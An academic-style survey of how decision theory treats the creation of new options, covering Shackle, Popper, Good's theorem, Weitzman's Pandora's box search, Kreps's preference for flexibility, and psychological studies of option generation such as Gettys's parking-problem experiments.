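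Economists later returned to some of Shackle's worries using non-additive probabilities, which allow an agent to give rain 0.3 and dry weather 0.5 and leave the remaining 0.2 unassigned. Basili and Zappia (2009), in *Shackle and modern decision theory*, take this work to confirm that Shackle was right to object to precise probabilities. It gives less support to his objection about the list, because the theory still assigns 1 to all the states taken together. The manufacturer would still have to be certain that her list of states was complete.

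Shackle sometimes rested his case on the more ambitious idea that a thought may have no cause. He wrote in *Economic Expectations* that, if so, history can make a fresh start whenever somebody thinks of something. Lewis (2017), in *Shackle on choice, imagination and creativity*, notes that critics have attacked Shackle for relying on a Cartesian picture of the mind. Lewis looks for a better foundation in the psychology of Friedrich Hayek, who had once supervised Shackle. It seems to me that the argument about lists doesn't depend on any of this. Shackle conceded in *Economic Expectations* that the question of uncaused thoughts hardly matters in practice, because nobody could gather and process enough information about the past to predict the future even if every thought had a cause.

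### Predicting an invention

Karl Popper gave a related argument that did not appeal to uncaused thoughts. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that social science cannot predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who worked out a future discovery in advance would already have made it. Popper still allowed for some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

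Applied to a single agent and her options, the argument runs as follows:

1. To give a probability to her inventing a particular option, an agent must be able to describe that option well enough to tell it apart from the other things she might invent.
2. If she can describe an option that well, she already has it in mind.
3. She cannot invent later what she already has in mind.
4. So if she is going to invent a particular option later, she has no probability today for inventing it.

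The second premise is the weak point. A doctor can estimate the probability that a vaccine against some disease will arrive within ten years without knowing how to make one, because she can describe the vaccine by what it would do. Similarly, the walker might wonder whether she will ever find something that keeps her head dry and leaves her hands free, without thinking of a hood. If such descriptions pick out a particular option, the premise is false. Otherwise the premise is plausible, but the conclusion covers only options described in enough detail to carry out. I think the argument is sound on this narrower reading, and it is enough to show that Monday's decision tree cannot have a branch labelled "wear the hooded jacket".

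The walker can still expect to think of something. Suppose that in 10 of the last 40 wet weeks she came up with an option better than the best on her list, and that the average improvement was 0.8 units of utility. If she expects next week to be like those 40, she has a one in four chance of an improvement, and her expected gain is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. She should then be willing to sacrifice up to 0.2 units of utility today to keep her plans open. She can calculate this without describing any option she might invent.

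Shackle would have questioned the figures. In *Economic Expectations* he argued that frequencies give knowledge only where people can repeat a trial many times under the same conditions. With a new business, the conditions change before there have been enough repetitions, and the record becomes something like a tipster's opinion about a horse race. This applies with some force to inventions, since each one changes what is left to invent. The walker's 0.2 is therefore an unreliable estimate, but she can use it without contradicting Popper's argument.

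The estimate is also less useful than a description of the invention would be. She can use the 0.2 to decide how long to put off buying an expensive umbrella, but not whether to stock up on waterproof cloth or bamboo, because to prepare for a particular invention she would need to know what it was.

Popper's argument also depends on who makes the prediction. A friend from a town where everyone wears hoods could estimate well the chance that the walker will think of one by Friday. He already has the idea, so he can predict it without inventing anything.

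### Deutsch and Yudkowsky on creativity

The physicist David Deutsch (2011) argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* that the creation of new options is the centre of decision-making, and that people leave it out when they picture a decision as using a formula to weigh existing options. His chapter "Choices" is largely about voting systems and the rules for sharing out seats in the United States House of Representatives, where mathematicians have shown that no rule can meet every condition that seems reasonable. Deutsch concluded that people were asking the wrong question. On his account, a good option prevails because criticism has eliminated its rivals, leaving nothing to weigh.

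This is a fair description of some decisions. If the walker had thought of a garment worth 6 in the rain, as much as an umbrella, and 10 in dry weather, as much as free hands, she could have dropped both old options without considering the weather. The jacket she did think of is worse than the umbrella in rain and worse than free hands in dry weather, so she still has to weigh it against both. And on a morning when she thinks of nothing new, she still has to choose whether to take the umbrella. Deutsch is right that a formula for weighing options cannot produce a jacket, but the walker still needs the formula after she has thought of one.

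Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, had already argued in his essay "Lawful Creativity" (2008) that invention is less lawless than it looks. He was answering the view that creativity means breaking rules, so nobody can state a rule for it. His example is the internal combustion engine. An engineer who knew only horse-drawn vehicles would have expected burning fuel on board to destroy the buggy. The engine is a creative idea because the vehicle still goes somewhere, whereas an explosion would only have confirmed that horses were a good idea.

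Surprise alone is therefore not enough to make something creative. In information theory, an event of probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to report, so a one-in-a-million quantum event takes 20 bits. An engineer who was 99.99 per cent sure that a good vehicle is not on fire would need about 14 bits to report the exception. The quantum event is more surprising, but nobody would call it creative. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a creative solution ranks high in the observer's preferences but low in his search order. The engineer would have liked the engine, but he would have taken a long time to think of it.

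On this account, an inventor may change nearly all her immediate aims, from harnessing horses to burning fuel, but she needs some standard for judging whether the result is a solution. This is a good reply to the claim that creating options takes an agent outside decision theory altogether, because a utility function can supply that standard. The walker can use the same preferences she applied to the umbrella to recognise the jacket as an improvement.

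Yudkowsky's account is a weaker reply to Deutsch, whose complaint was about where the options come from. Saying that the inventor had a better search order than the engineer doesn't explain how she came by it. Simon had left the same gap when he said that nobody could predict the order in which a chess player looks at moves. Yudkowsky's engineer also already has words for vehicles, fuel and fire, and he gives a burning vehicle a very low probability of being any good. A person who is unaware of a possibility gives it no probability at all, and she may lack the words to put it anywhere in her search order.

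An orderly search can also be unpredictable. A computer factoring a large number follows fixed rules at every step, yet its programmer may have no way to learn the answer except to let it finish. Yudkowsky's claim that invention is lawful is therefore compatible with Popper's claim that the inventor cannot foresee the result. Only Shackle's appeal to uncaused thoughts is in real difficulty, and his argument about incomplete lists did not depend on it.

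### Describing the agent and advising her

Some of these objections concern how an observer should represent the agent, and others concern what advice she can get from the theory before she chooses. Simon's concerns both. Suppose an observer sees the walker take the umbrella and assumes that she maximises expected utility over the two acts. He will infer that she thinks the probability of rain is at least 5/11. In fact she thinks it is 0.4, and took the umbrella because it was satisfactory in either weather. To represent her correctly, he has to know her aspiration level and which options she looked at. As advice, Simon's rule helps her decide whether to keep looking for options, but not what to look for.

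Shackle's incomplete list and Popper's argument are mainly problems for using decision theory to give advice. After the hoods have arrived, an observer writing the umbrella manufacturer's history can draw up a list for each date, with probabilities that add up to 1, and show that she chose well given her own beliefs and preferences. The manufacturer could not have used that list when she was deciding about the factory. An economist forecasting her decisions has the same difficulty if he has never thought of hoods either, so the observer's advantage comes from knowing about the invention, not from being someone other than the decision-maker.

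Deutsch's complaint is almost entirely about advice. An observer can add the walker's invention to the table afterwards, but the table did not help her invent it. Yudkowsky's point about surprise concerns the observer, since an engineer's astonishment at the engine reflects the engineer's expectations and is no evidence that the inventor worked without rules. His point about standards does offer the inventor some advice, which is to keep the purpose of the journey while giving up the horses. She can use that purpose to test an idea once she has one.

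## Searching for options as an ordinary act, 1961 to 2001

The walker can also use decision theory to decide whether to go and look for a new option. Suppose the cupboard under the stairs offers her the same one in four chance of a 0.8 improvement that she gave to thinking of something new, and that rummaging in it would cost her 0.1 units of utility. "Look in the cupboard first" can go into her table as a third act, with an expected utility of

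6.0 + 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 6.1,

which is slightly more than the 6.0 she gets by leaving at once. She compares looking with not looking in the same way as she compares the umbrella with free hands, and Simon's question of when to stop becomes one more thing to calculate.

### Stigler's shopper

The economist George Stigler made the first well-known calculation of this kind in *The Economics of Information* (1961). Sellers often ask different prices for the same good, and a buyer has to spend time visiting them to find a low one. In his example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50. If she visits two, she pays $3 only when both ask it, so the lower price averages $2.25. With three visits the average is $2.125, and each further visit saves her half as much as the one before. Stigler's rule was to add visits until the expected saving from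 one more is less than its cost. If a visit costs 10 cents, she should make the third, which saves 12.5 cents, but not the fourth, which would save only about 6. Including the cost of her three visits, she spends $2.425 on average.

This buyer sets the number of visits in advance, but she can do better by deciding after each visit whether to continue. If the first seller asks $2, she has no reason to visit another. If he asks $3, one more visit gives her an even chance of saving a dollar. Searching until she finds a $2 price takes two visits on average, for an average total of $2.20 including the purchase. This is also her reservation price, the price at which she would be indifferent between buying and visiting one more seller, because the expected saving from another visit, 0.5 × ($2.20 − $2.00), equals the visit's cost of $0.10.

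The shops are among the buyer's options from the start. She could buy from any of them at whatever price the seller asks, and a visit only tells her what that price is. Her search gathers information about acts already available to her.

### Good's theorem

Good's 1967 theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, has a very short proof. Let the agent have acts *A*₁, *A*₂, … and states *K*₁, *K*₂, …, and suppose that an observation will have one of the results *e*₁, *e*₂, …. For each act and each result, define

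*g*(*k*, *j*) = Σ *P*(*K*ᵢ) · *P*(*e*ₖ | *K*ᵢ) · *U*(*A*ⱼ, *K*ᵢ), summing over the states.

The quantity *g*(*k*, *j*) is the part of act *j*'s expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is *e*ₖ. If she chooses now, she must take the same act whatever the result, so her highest expected utility is maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*). If she observes first, she can take the best act for each result, which gives her Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*). (After result *e*ₖ, act *j* has expected utility *g*(*k*, *j*) / *P*(*e*ₖ), and multiplying this by the result's probability, *P*(*e*ₖ), gives *g*(*k*, *j*).) In the walker's case, the results are a cloudy and a clear sky.

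| | Cloudy | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 2.28 | 3.12 | 5.40 |
| No umbrella | 1.20 | 4.80 | 6.00 |
| Best in the column | 2.28 | 4.80 | 7.08 |

The sum of the best entry from each column is at least as large as the sum of any row. It is larger unless one act is best for every result the agent thinks possible, in which case the observation could not have affected her choice.

Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Savage had proved a form of the theorem before Good, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

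Skyrms also set out the proof's assumptions. Making the observation must not affect the states, and the agent must have the same acts available afterwards as before. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello violates the first condition when he checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that she will update by conditioning and then choose the best act. Someone who expects to draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence, or to act against the right one, may be better off not looking. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". A quiz contestant who forfeits the prize if she looks up the answer should not look it up, even if looking has no other downside.

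The theorem also fails in Jeffrey's version of decision theory, where an act can be good because it is evidence of something good. Skyrms's example uses Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose her predictions are right nine times in ten, and utility is proportional to money. By Jeffrey's formula, taking only the opaque box is worth $900,000. An agent who first looks inside it will take both boxes whatever is there, because that adds $1,000 to the known contents. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is probably empty, so looking is worth only 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, and the agent refuses free information. Savage's theory avoids this because its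 probabilities do not depend on the act.

In another respect, the theorem is more general than Good's proof suggests. Skyrms showed that it does not require an observation, as long as the agent regards the coming change in her beliefs as learning. This means, roughly, that if she supposes she will end up giving rain a probability of 0.7, then on that supposition she must give it 0.7 now. Her present probability is then the average of the ones she might come to have. The theorem can therefore apply even if she only sits and thinks, hoping that something will strike her. If the walker believes an hour's thought has a 0.4 chance of leaving her probability of rain at 0.7 and a 0.6 chance of leaving it at 0.2, the hour is worth 7.08 to her, the same as looking at the sky.

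An inventor may sit and think up a new option, but the walker in this calculation finishes thinking with a better estimate of the rain and the same two acts. Suppose that from the window she might also see a neighbour in a hooded jacket and think of wearing one herself. Good's inequality would still hold, because adding an act cannot lower the best entry in any column. But 7.08 would then be only a lower limit on the value of looking out. To work out the rest, she would need to know how likely she was to see something that suggested a new act, and how much that act would be worth to her.

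### Weitzman's boxes

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, took those numbers as given and solved the problem completely. His agent, whom he called Pandora, faces several closed boxes. Each contains a prize, and she knows the prize's probability distribution and the cost of opening the box. The prizes are independent, so she learns nothing about the others by opening one. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and stops when she likes. She then keeps the best prize she has found, or a fallback she had at the start.

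In principle she could solve this as a decision tree, but the tree soon becomes unmanageable as the number of boxes grows. Weitzman found that she needs only one number for each box. The reservation value *z* of a box with opening cost *c* and prize *X* is the solution of

*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)],

where E stands for the average over the possible prizes. If she already had a prize worth exactly *z*, the average improvement from opening the box would just pay for opening it.

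Suppose box one costs 10 to open and holds 0 or 100 with equal chance. Its reservation value *z* satisfies 10 = 0.5 × (100 − *z*), so *z* = 80. Box two also costs 10 and holds 300 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Then 10 = 0.1 × (300 − *z*), so *z* = 200. Weitzman's rule is to open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and to stop once the best prize found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The searcher should therefore open box two first, although its average prize is 30 and box one's is 50.

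Starting with box two is better, though this looks wrong at first. If she starts with box one, she goes on to box two whether she finds 100 or nothing, because both are less than 200. She always opens both boxes, and her average gain is 55. If she starts with box two and finds 300, she can stop. Otherwise she opens box one. She ends up with the same prize in either order, but when she starts with box two, one time in ten she saves the cost of opening box one, so her average gain is 56.

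Weitzman proved the rule by showing that any plan that opens a box with a lower reservation value first can be improved. According to the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), Kleinberg and colleagues found a new interpretation almost forty years later. In it, a backer pays for opening each box and in return takes any part of the prize above the box's reservation value, *z*, if the searcher keeps that prize. By the definition of *z*, he breaks even on average if she keeps every prize that exceeds *z* and loses money if she does not, so his offer cannot leave her worse off on average. With his backing, both boxes are free to open, and for her box one holds 80 or nothing and box two holds 200 or nothing. The larger of the two prizes averages 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 80 = 56. No plan can be worth more than that, and Weitzman's rule achieves it.

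### Why a wider spread helps

The reservation value depends only on the prizes above it. Suppose box one held 60 or 100 instead of 0 or 100. Its average prize would rise from 50 to 80, but its reservation value would still be 80, and box two would still come first. The smaller prize has a large effect on how much she gains but none on the order, because the reason to open a box now rather than later is the chance of finding a prize good enough to end the search.

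Spreading out a box's possible prizes while keeping the same average therefore raises its reservation value or leaves it unchanged. Take three boxes that each cost 10 to open and have an average prize of 50. A box that certainly holds 50 has a reservation value of 40. One that holds 0 or 100 with equal chance has a reservation value of 80, and one that holds 500 with a chance of 0.1, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation value of 400. A wider spread can raise the value because the agent can take a good prize but leave a bad one in the box.

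Weitzman's example was a research department with two ideas for a cheaper way of making a product. The alpha process would save 100 or 55 with equal probability, and developing it takes one period and costs 15. The omega process would save 240 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and developing it takes two periods and costs 20. With interest at 10 per cent a period, the expected value of alpha alone is 55.5 and that of omega alone is 19.7. The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and saves more on average. Omega has the higher reservation value, about 58 against 56 for alpha after allowing for the delay. Starting with omega gives an expected value of 56.3, and starting with alpha gives 55.9. The advantage is small, and if the department can afford only one project, it should choose alpha.

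Weitzman measured prizes in money and left out risk aversion, which would shift the search towards safer boxes. He also assumed that the agent must open a box before taking what is in it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, dropped that assumption and found that both the search order and the stopping rule can change. In the example with two boxes, an agent who has found box two empty should take box one unopened. Doing so is worth 50 to her, compared with 40 if she pays to look inside, and having this option raises the value of her whole plan from 56 to 65.

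### What Pandora has to know

Reservation values make it easy to add a box late. Suppose someone brings a third box that costs 5 to open and is equally likely to hold 150 or nothing. Its reservation value is 140, so it goes between the other two, and she does not have to recalculate anything about them. Under minimax regret, by contrast, a new act could reverse her ranking of the old ones.

She cannot use the rule to decide whether to wait for a third box. Suppose she has opened both boxes and found 100 in box one. She stops, because no closed box remains. Waiting might be better if she thought another box might arrive tomorrow, but Weitzman listed "randomly generated new opportunities" among the things his model left out. Some economists had studied such opportunities for boxes that are all alike, but he warned that with different kinds of boxes the best plan is typically complicated.

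The assumption that the searcher knows the distributions is also strong, but it can be partly avoided. In *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) let the searcher learn about the distributions as she went along, and showed that she should still search by reservation prices under a large class of learning rules. But she still begins with a set of alternatives that she can tell apart.

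Weitzman's agent does not need to know in detail what is in a box. The model represents each prize only as a number, so the research department can value a successful omega process at 240 before anyone has designed one. In this respect, the agent can prepare for an invention. She describes it by what it would save, and Popper's argument does not rule out descriptions of that kind.

She does need the list of boxes. Somebody in the department must already have thought of omega as a line of research and estimated its chance of success. An estimate based on the record of similar projects may be quite good, though Shackle's doubts about such records apply here too. If nobody has thought of omega, the department has only one box and develops alpha. An agent who knew only of box one would open it and gain 40 on average. Knowing of box two would have raised this to 56, but she could not learn that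 without knowing of box two.

### Kreps on flexibility

The May 1979 issue of *Econometrica* that carried Weitzman's paper also contained Kreps (1979), *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Kreps studied an agent who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. In Savage's theory, a menu is worth only as much as its best item, so a menu of two items is never worth more than the better one alone. But people often pay to keep two options open, and Kreps wanted to know what the preferences of an agent who does this had to look like.

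Suppose the walker is renting a cottage for a week next summer, and the cottages differ only in what hangs in the hall. The items are an umbrella, a jacket and a waxed cape, and each cottage offers some selection of them. Kreps's axioms concern her ranking of the selections:

1. She can compare any two menus, and her ranking is consistent, so that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*.
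2. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. This is the preference for flexibility.
3. If adding certain items to a menu makes it no better, then adding the same items to a larger menu that contains it makes that one no better either.

Kreps proved that an agent with a finite set of items satisfies these axioms exactly when we can represent her as valuing each menu *x* by

*V*(*x*) = Σ max *u*(*a*, *s*), with the maximum over the items *a* in *x* and the sum over *s*.

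Each *s* is a subjective state, a taste that she might have when she chooses from the menu. She acts as if she expects to learn her taste and then take the item that suits it best, and as if she values the menu by adding up the results across all the possible tastes. Suppose there are two such tastes.

| | Wants free hands | Wants to stay fully dry | Value as the only item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 2 | 7 | 9 |
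| Jacket | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Cape | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If a cottage can have only one item, she wants the cape. A cottage with the umbrella and the jacket is worth 6 + 7 = 13, more than the cape alone or any other pair. Adding the cape to that pair leaves the value at 13, because under either taste she would take the umbrella or the jacket instead. By the third axiom, the cape would still add nothing if the cottage also had a poncho.

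Kreps assumed only a set of items and a ranking of menus, and derived the tastes from these, so the walker does not have to mention free hands or dryness. Savage likewise derived probabilities from a ranking of acts.

### Unforeseen contingencies

In 1992 Kreps proposed a more ambitious reading of his theorem, on which it describes an agent who knows that her picture of the future is incomplete but cannot say what is missing. The walker may want both an umbrella and a jacket in the hall because something she cannot foresee might make her prefer one to the other by next summer. Savage's theory requires her to start with a list of states, whereas Kreps's requires only that she rank the cottages. If her ranking satisfies his axioms, she acts as if she had a list of possible tastes and maximised expected utility over it. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel,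 Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) developed this reading.

One difficulty was that many different lists could fit the same ranking. Dekel and colleagues gave the example of an agent who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. The two accounts of such an agent below each use three tastes and the same garments.

| | Utilities under the first account | Utilities under the second account |
|---|---|---|
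| Umbrella | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Jacket | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Cape | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Under both accounts, any two garments are worth 5 and all three are worth 6. A single garment is worth 4 under the first account and 3 under the second. The accounts rank menus identically but share no tastes, since every taste in the first ranks two garments equally and no taste in the second does. It is hard to treat the subjective states as the agent's own view of the future if her preferences fit such different sets of states.

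To decide between the two accounts, Dekel and colleagues allowed lotteries on the menus. Suppose one hall has the umbrella and a ticket that gives an even chance of the jacket or the cape. A second hall has the same two items plus a ticket that gives an even chance of the umbrella or the jacket. Under the first account both halls are worth 5, because the extra ticket is never the best thing to take. Under the second account the hall without the extra ticket is worth 4.5 and the hall with it is worth 5. Whether the agent values having the extra ticket is therefore evidence about which tastes to attribute to her.

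They proved that the set of tastes is essentially unique if each later taste obeys expected utility theory, so that a ticket is worth the average of what it might give. An agent has such a representation only if her ranking of menus is consistent and continuous, and she prefers at least one menu to another. She must also not care whether she may toss a coin to choose between the items on a menu. She need not prefer bigger menus. Someone trying to eat well may prefer a menu without cake, and her set of tastes then includes one for cake that counts against any menu that satisfies it. An agent whose ranking shows more uncertainty about the future than another's, in a sense they made precise, must also have a larger set of tastes.

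In 2007, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues published a correction acknowledging that two of the accompanying theorems needed stronger axioms. In one counterexample, from Jacob Sagi, an agent with two possible tastes values a menu by multiplying the best utility it offers under one taste by the best it offers under the other. If *a* is worth 0 under both tastes, and *b* is worth 0 under one and 1 under the other, then adding *b* to a menu containing only *a* leaves its value at 0, although she would be better off with *b* under one of her tastes. Her ranking satisfies the original axioms, but it cannot have the representation stated in the theorem, in which an improvement under any taste raises a menu's value. In the corrected result for the additive formula, the original continuity axiom is enough if adding options never makes a menu worse.

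The agent's choices among menus identify her tastes but not their probabilities, because giving a taste half the weight and doubling all its utilities leaves every menu with the same value. Ahn and Sarver later showed that an observer can recover the probabilities if he also sees what she picks from the menu when the time comes. He can then also detect a taste that she completely overlooked. If the walker pays nothing extra in the winter to have a jacket in the hall, but takes it instead of the umbrella on one wet summer day in three, she has a taste that she did not allow for in the winter.

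It is still unclear whether the contingencies in Kreps's model are unforeseen. An agent who can survey everything she might come to want has arguably foreseen all that matters to her, even if she cannot say what events would make her want it. Dekel and colleagues recognised this but did not take a side, allowing that their representation might be literally true of the agent or that she might only behave as if it were. So they mostly wrote of "subjective contingencies" rather than "unforeseen" ones.

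On either reading, the agent must be able to name everything that could appear on any menu, because her preferences rank sets of those things. Dekel and colleagues noted that Kreps's approach takes only the set of feasible actions as given. The model allows for tastes she has not foreseen, but not for garments that nobody has thought of.

Suppose two cottages each have an umbrella and a jacket in the hall, and one also has an empty hook. The walker might pay a little more rent for the cottage with the hook, since someone may invent something to hang on it by next summer. In Kreps's model both cottages offer the same menu, so she has to be indifferent between them. She could add "whatever is on the hook by then" to the list of items, and it would need a utility under each taste. An observer might infer those utilities from the extra rent she would pay, but they don't help her decide how much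 extra to offer.

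## How people come up with options, 1982 to 2021

How much the walker should pay for the empty hook depends partly on how good people are at thinking of things to hang on it. Decision theorists have mostly left that question to psychologists because they assume we can study how an agent ranks her options without knowing how she came up with them. That assumption would be safe if people listed all their options before judging any of them.

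Alexander (1982), in *Design in the Decision-Making Process*, found a different order of events in three real decisions: American policy on Vietnam in the 1960s, the search for a site for a third London airport, and the response of a University of Wisconsin task force to budget cuts. The airport commission collected 78 feasible sites, and the task force thought up 29 proposals in two days of brainstorming. In all three cases, people then informally discarded most of the options and formally assessed only a few. The task force had to offer savings, so it dropped the proposals that would have brought in new revenue. Alexander concluded that this early screening, not the later analysis, had removed the best options.

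He identified the best options with hindsight, and he acknowledged that nobody could generalise from three cases. But the cases show how an observer could go wrong by starting from the shortlist. The observer would see the airport commission comparing its last few sites with great care, and would miss the rougher comparisons that had eliminated the others.

### The parking problem

The psychologist Charles Gettys and his group at the University of Oklahoma tried to count the options people miss. Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, describes an experiment in which students played representatives on the university's parking committee. They wrote down every way they could think of to relieve the parking shortage, good or bad, with no time limit. The experimenters pooled the answers, sorted them into a tree so that minor variations would not count as separate ideas,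 and had the ideas rated for quality.

The average student listed 11.2 actions, and about 2.5 of them had a utility above 45 on a scale where the best action scored 100. The pool contained 25 actions that good. These were the top five:

| Action | Utility | Students who listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the trolley and campus transit | 100 | 7% |
| Build a high-rise car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Put more small-car spaces in student lots | 60 | 7% |
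| Have employees park at the university arena and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Build lots around the town and shuttle students in | 57.5 | 3% |

The student newspaper had been giving the high-rise car park a lot of publicity at the time, which probably explains the 63 per cent.

For someone who maximises expected utility, a list of options is worth only as much as its best item, so missing more than 20 good ideas need not do much harm. Suppose each student would have chosen the best action on her own list. A student who thought of the trolley loses nothing, one who thought of the car park but not the trolley loses 22.5 points, and one who thought of neither loses at least 40. The average loss is at least 26 points out of 100, however many students thought of both. Gettys's score instead added up the utilities of everything a student listed. That suits parking better than umbrellas, because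 a university can both build a car park and improve the trolley.

Lack of effort does not seem to explain the result. In a second study, one group could earn up to a dollar for each good action, another earned about 50 cents for each action of any quality, and a third got no bonus. The group paid for quality did no better than the unpaid one. The group paid for quantity did somewhat better, but students in all three groups still produced only two or three good actions each.

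They also underestimated how many good solutions they had missed. The typical student in each group guessed about three. Gettys compared the problem to high blood pressure, which the patient cannot feel. A person's own sense of what is left is therefore an unreliable guide to when to stop looking. The walker's record of 40 wet weeks was a slightly better guide, though it could include only the improvements she had eventually noticed.

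Pairs who discussed the parking problem did not do significantly better than one person alone, and their lists were worse than the combined lists of two people who had worked separately. In a third arrangement, a computer passed each student's ideas to a partner in another room, and both students believed the ideas came from an artificial intelligence program. These pairs produced 41 per cent more actions than the combined lists contained, but most of the extra actions were small variations on the partner's ideas, and the overall score was not significantly higher.

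### Ability and prompting

Individuals differed enormously. In a typical study the worst student listed two or three actions and the best listed more than 30. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their department could go on attracting and keeping good graduate students. They averaged 26 distinct actions each, compared with 12 for the earlier students on a different problem. Ten of the 12 thought of the action with the highest rating, which was to give students more money. (The graduate students did the rating.)

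The graduate students also beat undergraduates on a problem they had no special knowledge of, so expertise cannot fully explain their advantage. They scored about twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of household objects, such as a coat hanger. Engelmann and Gettys thought the ability measured by this test explained much of the difference, but they did not settle what effect expertise had.

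Gettys also suggested how a person arrives at an action. If her car will not start on a cold morning, she first remembers what worked on similar mornings, such as calling a cab. If no remembered action will do, she compares her situation with her goal and looks for something that would narrow the gap. She might think of taking a bus most of the way to the office and asking a colleague to pick her up from the stop. Or she might set herself the smaller goal of starting the car, and think of rolling it down the hill. She then imagines carrying out the idea and may find a flaw in it or a further choice along the way, so on this account she evaluates options while she is still generating them.

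If that is roughly right, a prompt that describes the gap should help more than a sample answer. In one of the Oklahoma experiments, students given general strategies for a shortage problem could turn them into specific actions, but students given specific actions were relatively unsuccessful at inferring the general strategy and finding other actions of the same kind. In another experiment, students who came back to a problem after a week mostly produced variations on their earlier answers.

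In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015), Johannes Siebert and Ralph Keeney prompted people with their own objectives. They ran five studies of decisions that mattered personally to the participants. In the first, people came up with fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they found. In the other four, prompting people with their objectives increased both the number and the quality of the alternatives. The walker could do this by asking herself what would keep her dry, and then what would leave her hands free.

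She also uses her objectives to compare the umbrella with the jacket, so the same list can help her both generate options and evaluate them. This is evidence that the two activities are related. It also means a decision theorist can recommend writing down the reasons for the utilities before filling in the rows of the decision table.

Alexander had recommended a more mechanical form of prompting, the "morphological box", which designers use to combine features of a product. In his adaptation for a city short of money, one side of a grid lists the city's activities and the other lists ways to save or raise money. For each cell, the user tries to think of an option that combines the two. Infrastructure and public enterprise, for example, might suggest a city-owned cable television service. Alexander stressed that the results would be no better than the user's knowledge and imagination.

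### What comes to mind first

The parking studies suggest that people should list more options, but an experiment with handball players suggests that fewer may be better. In *Take The First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed players videos of attacks and paused each one at the moment of decision. The players named the first move that came to mind for the player with the ball, listed any others they could think of, and then chose the one they thought best. Their earlier ideas tended to be better than their later ones, and players who listed fewer options made better and more consistent decisions.

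The two findings are compatible if memory helps handball players find good moves but is little help with the parking problem. A trained player has met thousands of similar attacks, so Gettys's first step, remembering what worked, will often give him the best move at once. Few students have ever had to reorganise a car park, so they have little relevant experience to draw on.

The handball result is still awkward for expected utility theory, because adding an option should never make the best available act worse. A player who thinks of a good pass, adds three poor ones and then chooses a poor one has made his mistake in ranking the options rather than in listing them. Perhaps he judges under pressure, and each extra option gives him another chance to make a mistake. The players with long lists may also have been weaker players to begin with.

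In *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (2021), Adam Morris, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues found that people use different judgments of value to come up with options and to choose between them. In nine online experiments with nearly 4,000 Americans, the options that came to mind were the ones that had been valuable in the past, even when that past value was irrelevant to the present problem. People then compared those few options by the standards that did apply.

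Suppose the umbrella has served the walker well on most wet days. It will then come to mind quickly, even on a day so windy that it will be useless, though she can reject it because of the wind. A jacket that has been a nuisance on most days may never come to mind on the one day when it would be best. So generating and evaluating options are different processes, but value affects both. An experimenter who supplies the options can learn how people compare them, but not how past value affects which options come to mind.

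Smaldino and Richerson extend the point beyond memory. They count as options only the behaviours a person considers, consciously or not, and argue that her senses, mood, personality, company and culture help determine which behaviours those are. A chess master considers plans that a beginner could not, and ignores moves that a beginner would waste time on. A shy guest at a party may look for ways to slip out for a drink, which would never occur to a bold guest who expects everyone to like her. Their catalogue of influences does not predict which options a person will consider, but it makes it hard to regard those options as a neutral starting point.

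### Specifying an option before it exists

Some management scholars in Paris have tried to build the creation of options into decision theory itself. Armand Hatchuel (2001), in *Towards Design Theory and Expandable Rationality*, compared friends choosing a film with friends planning a party. The filmgoers can go through the films showing in town and, like Simon's agent, stop at one that is good enough. The party planners have no such list and have to work out what kind of party they want while planning it. Hatchuel called the ability to do this "expandable rationality". Le Glatin, Le Masson and Weil (2017), in *Generative action and preference reversal in exploratory project management*, describe it as using action and design to expand one's knowledge and alternatives, instead of choosing the best from a fixed set.

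In *Designing Decisions in the Unknown*, Le Masson, Hatchuel and colleagues (2019) tried to turn this into a formal model. They begin with a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, which must either hit pedestrians or crash into a wall and kill its passengers. Most people who hear the dilemma want a third option. Le Masson and colleagues complain that earlier researchers modeling such situations say managers must generate new options, but then describe a manager who sees only part of an ideal, complete set of options. They want a model that extends the set and still includes ordinary decision theory.

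Their central idea is a "decision-driven design path", which guides how people create a better decision problem from the present one but is not yet a decision itself. They distinguish four types of path, and argue that the theory can be used to study a "generation bias" in what people manage to think of, just as psychologists study biases in how people choose.

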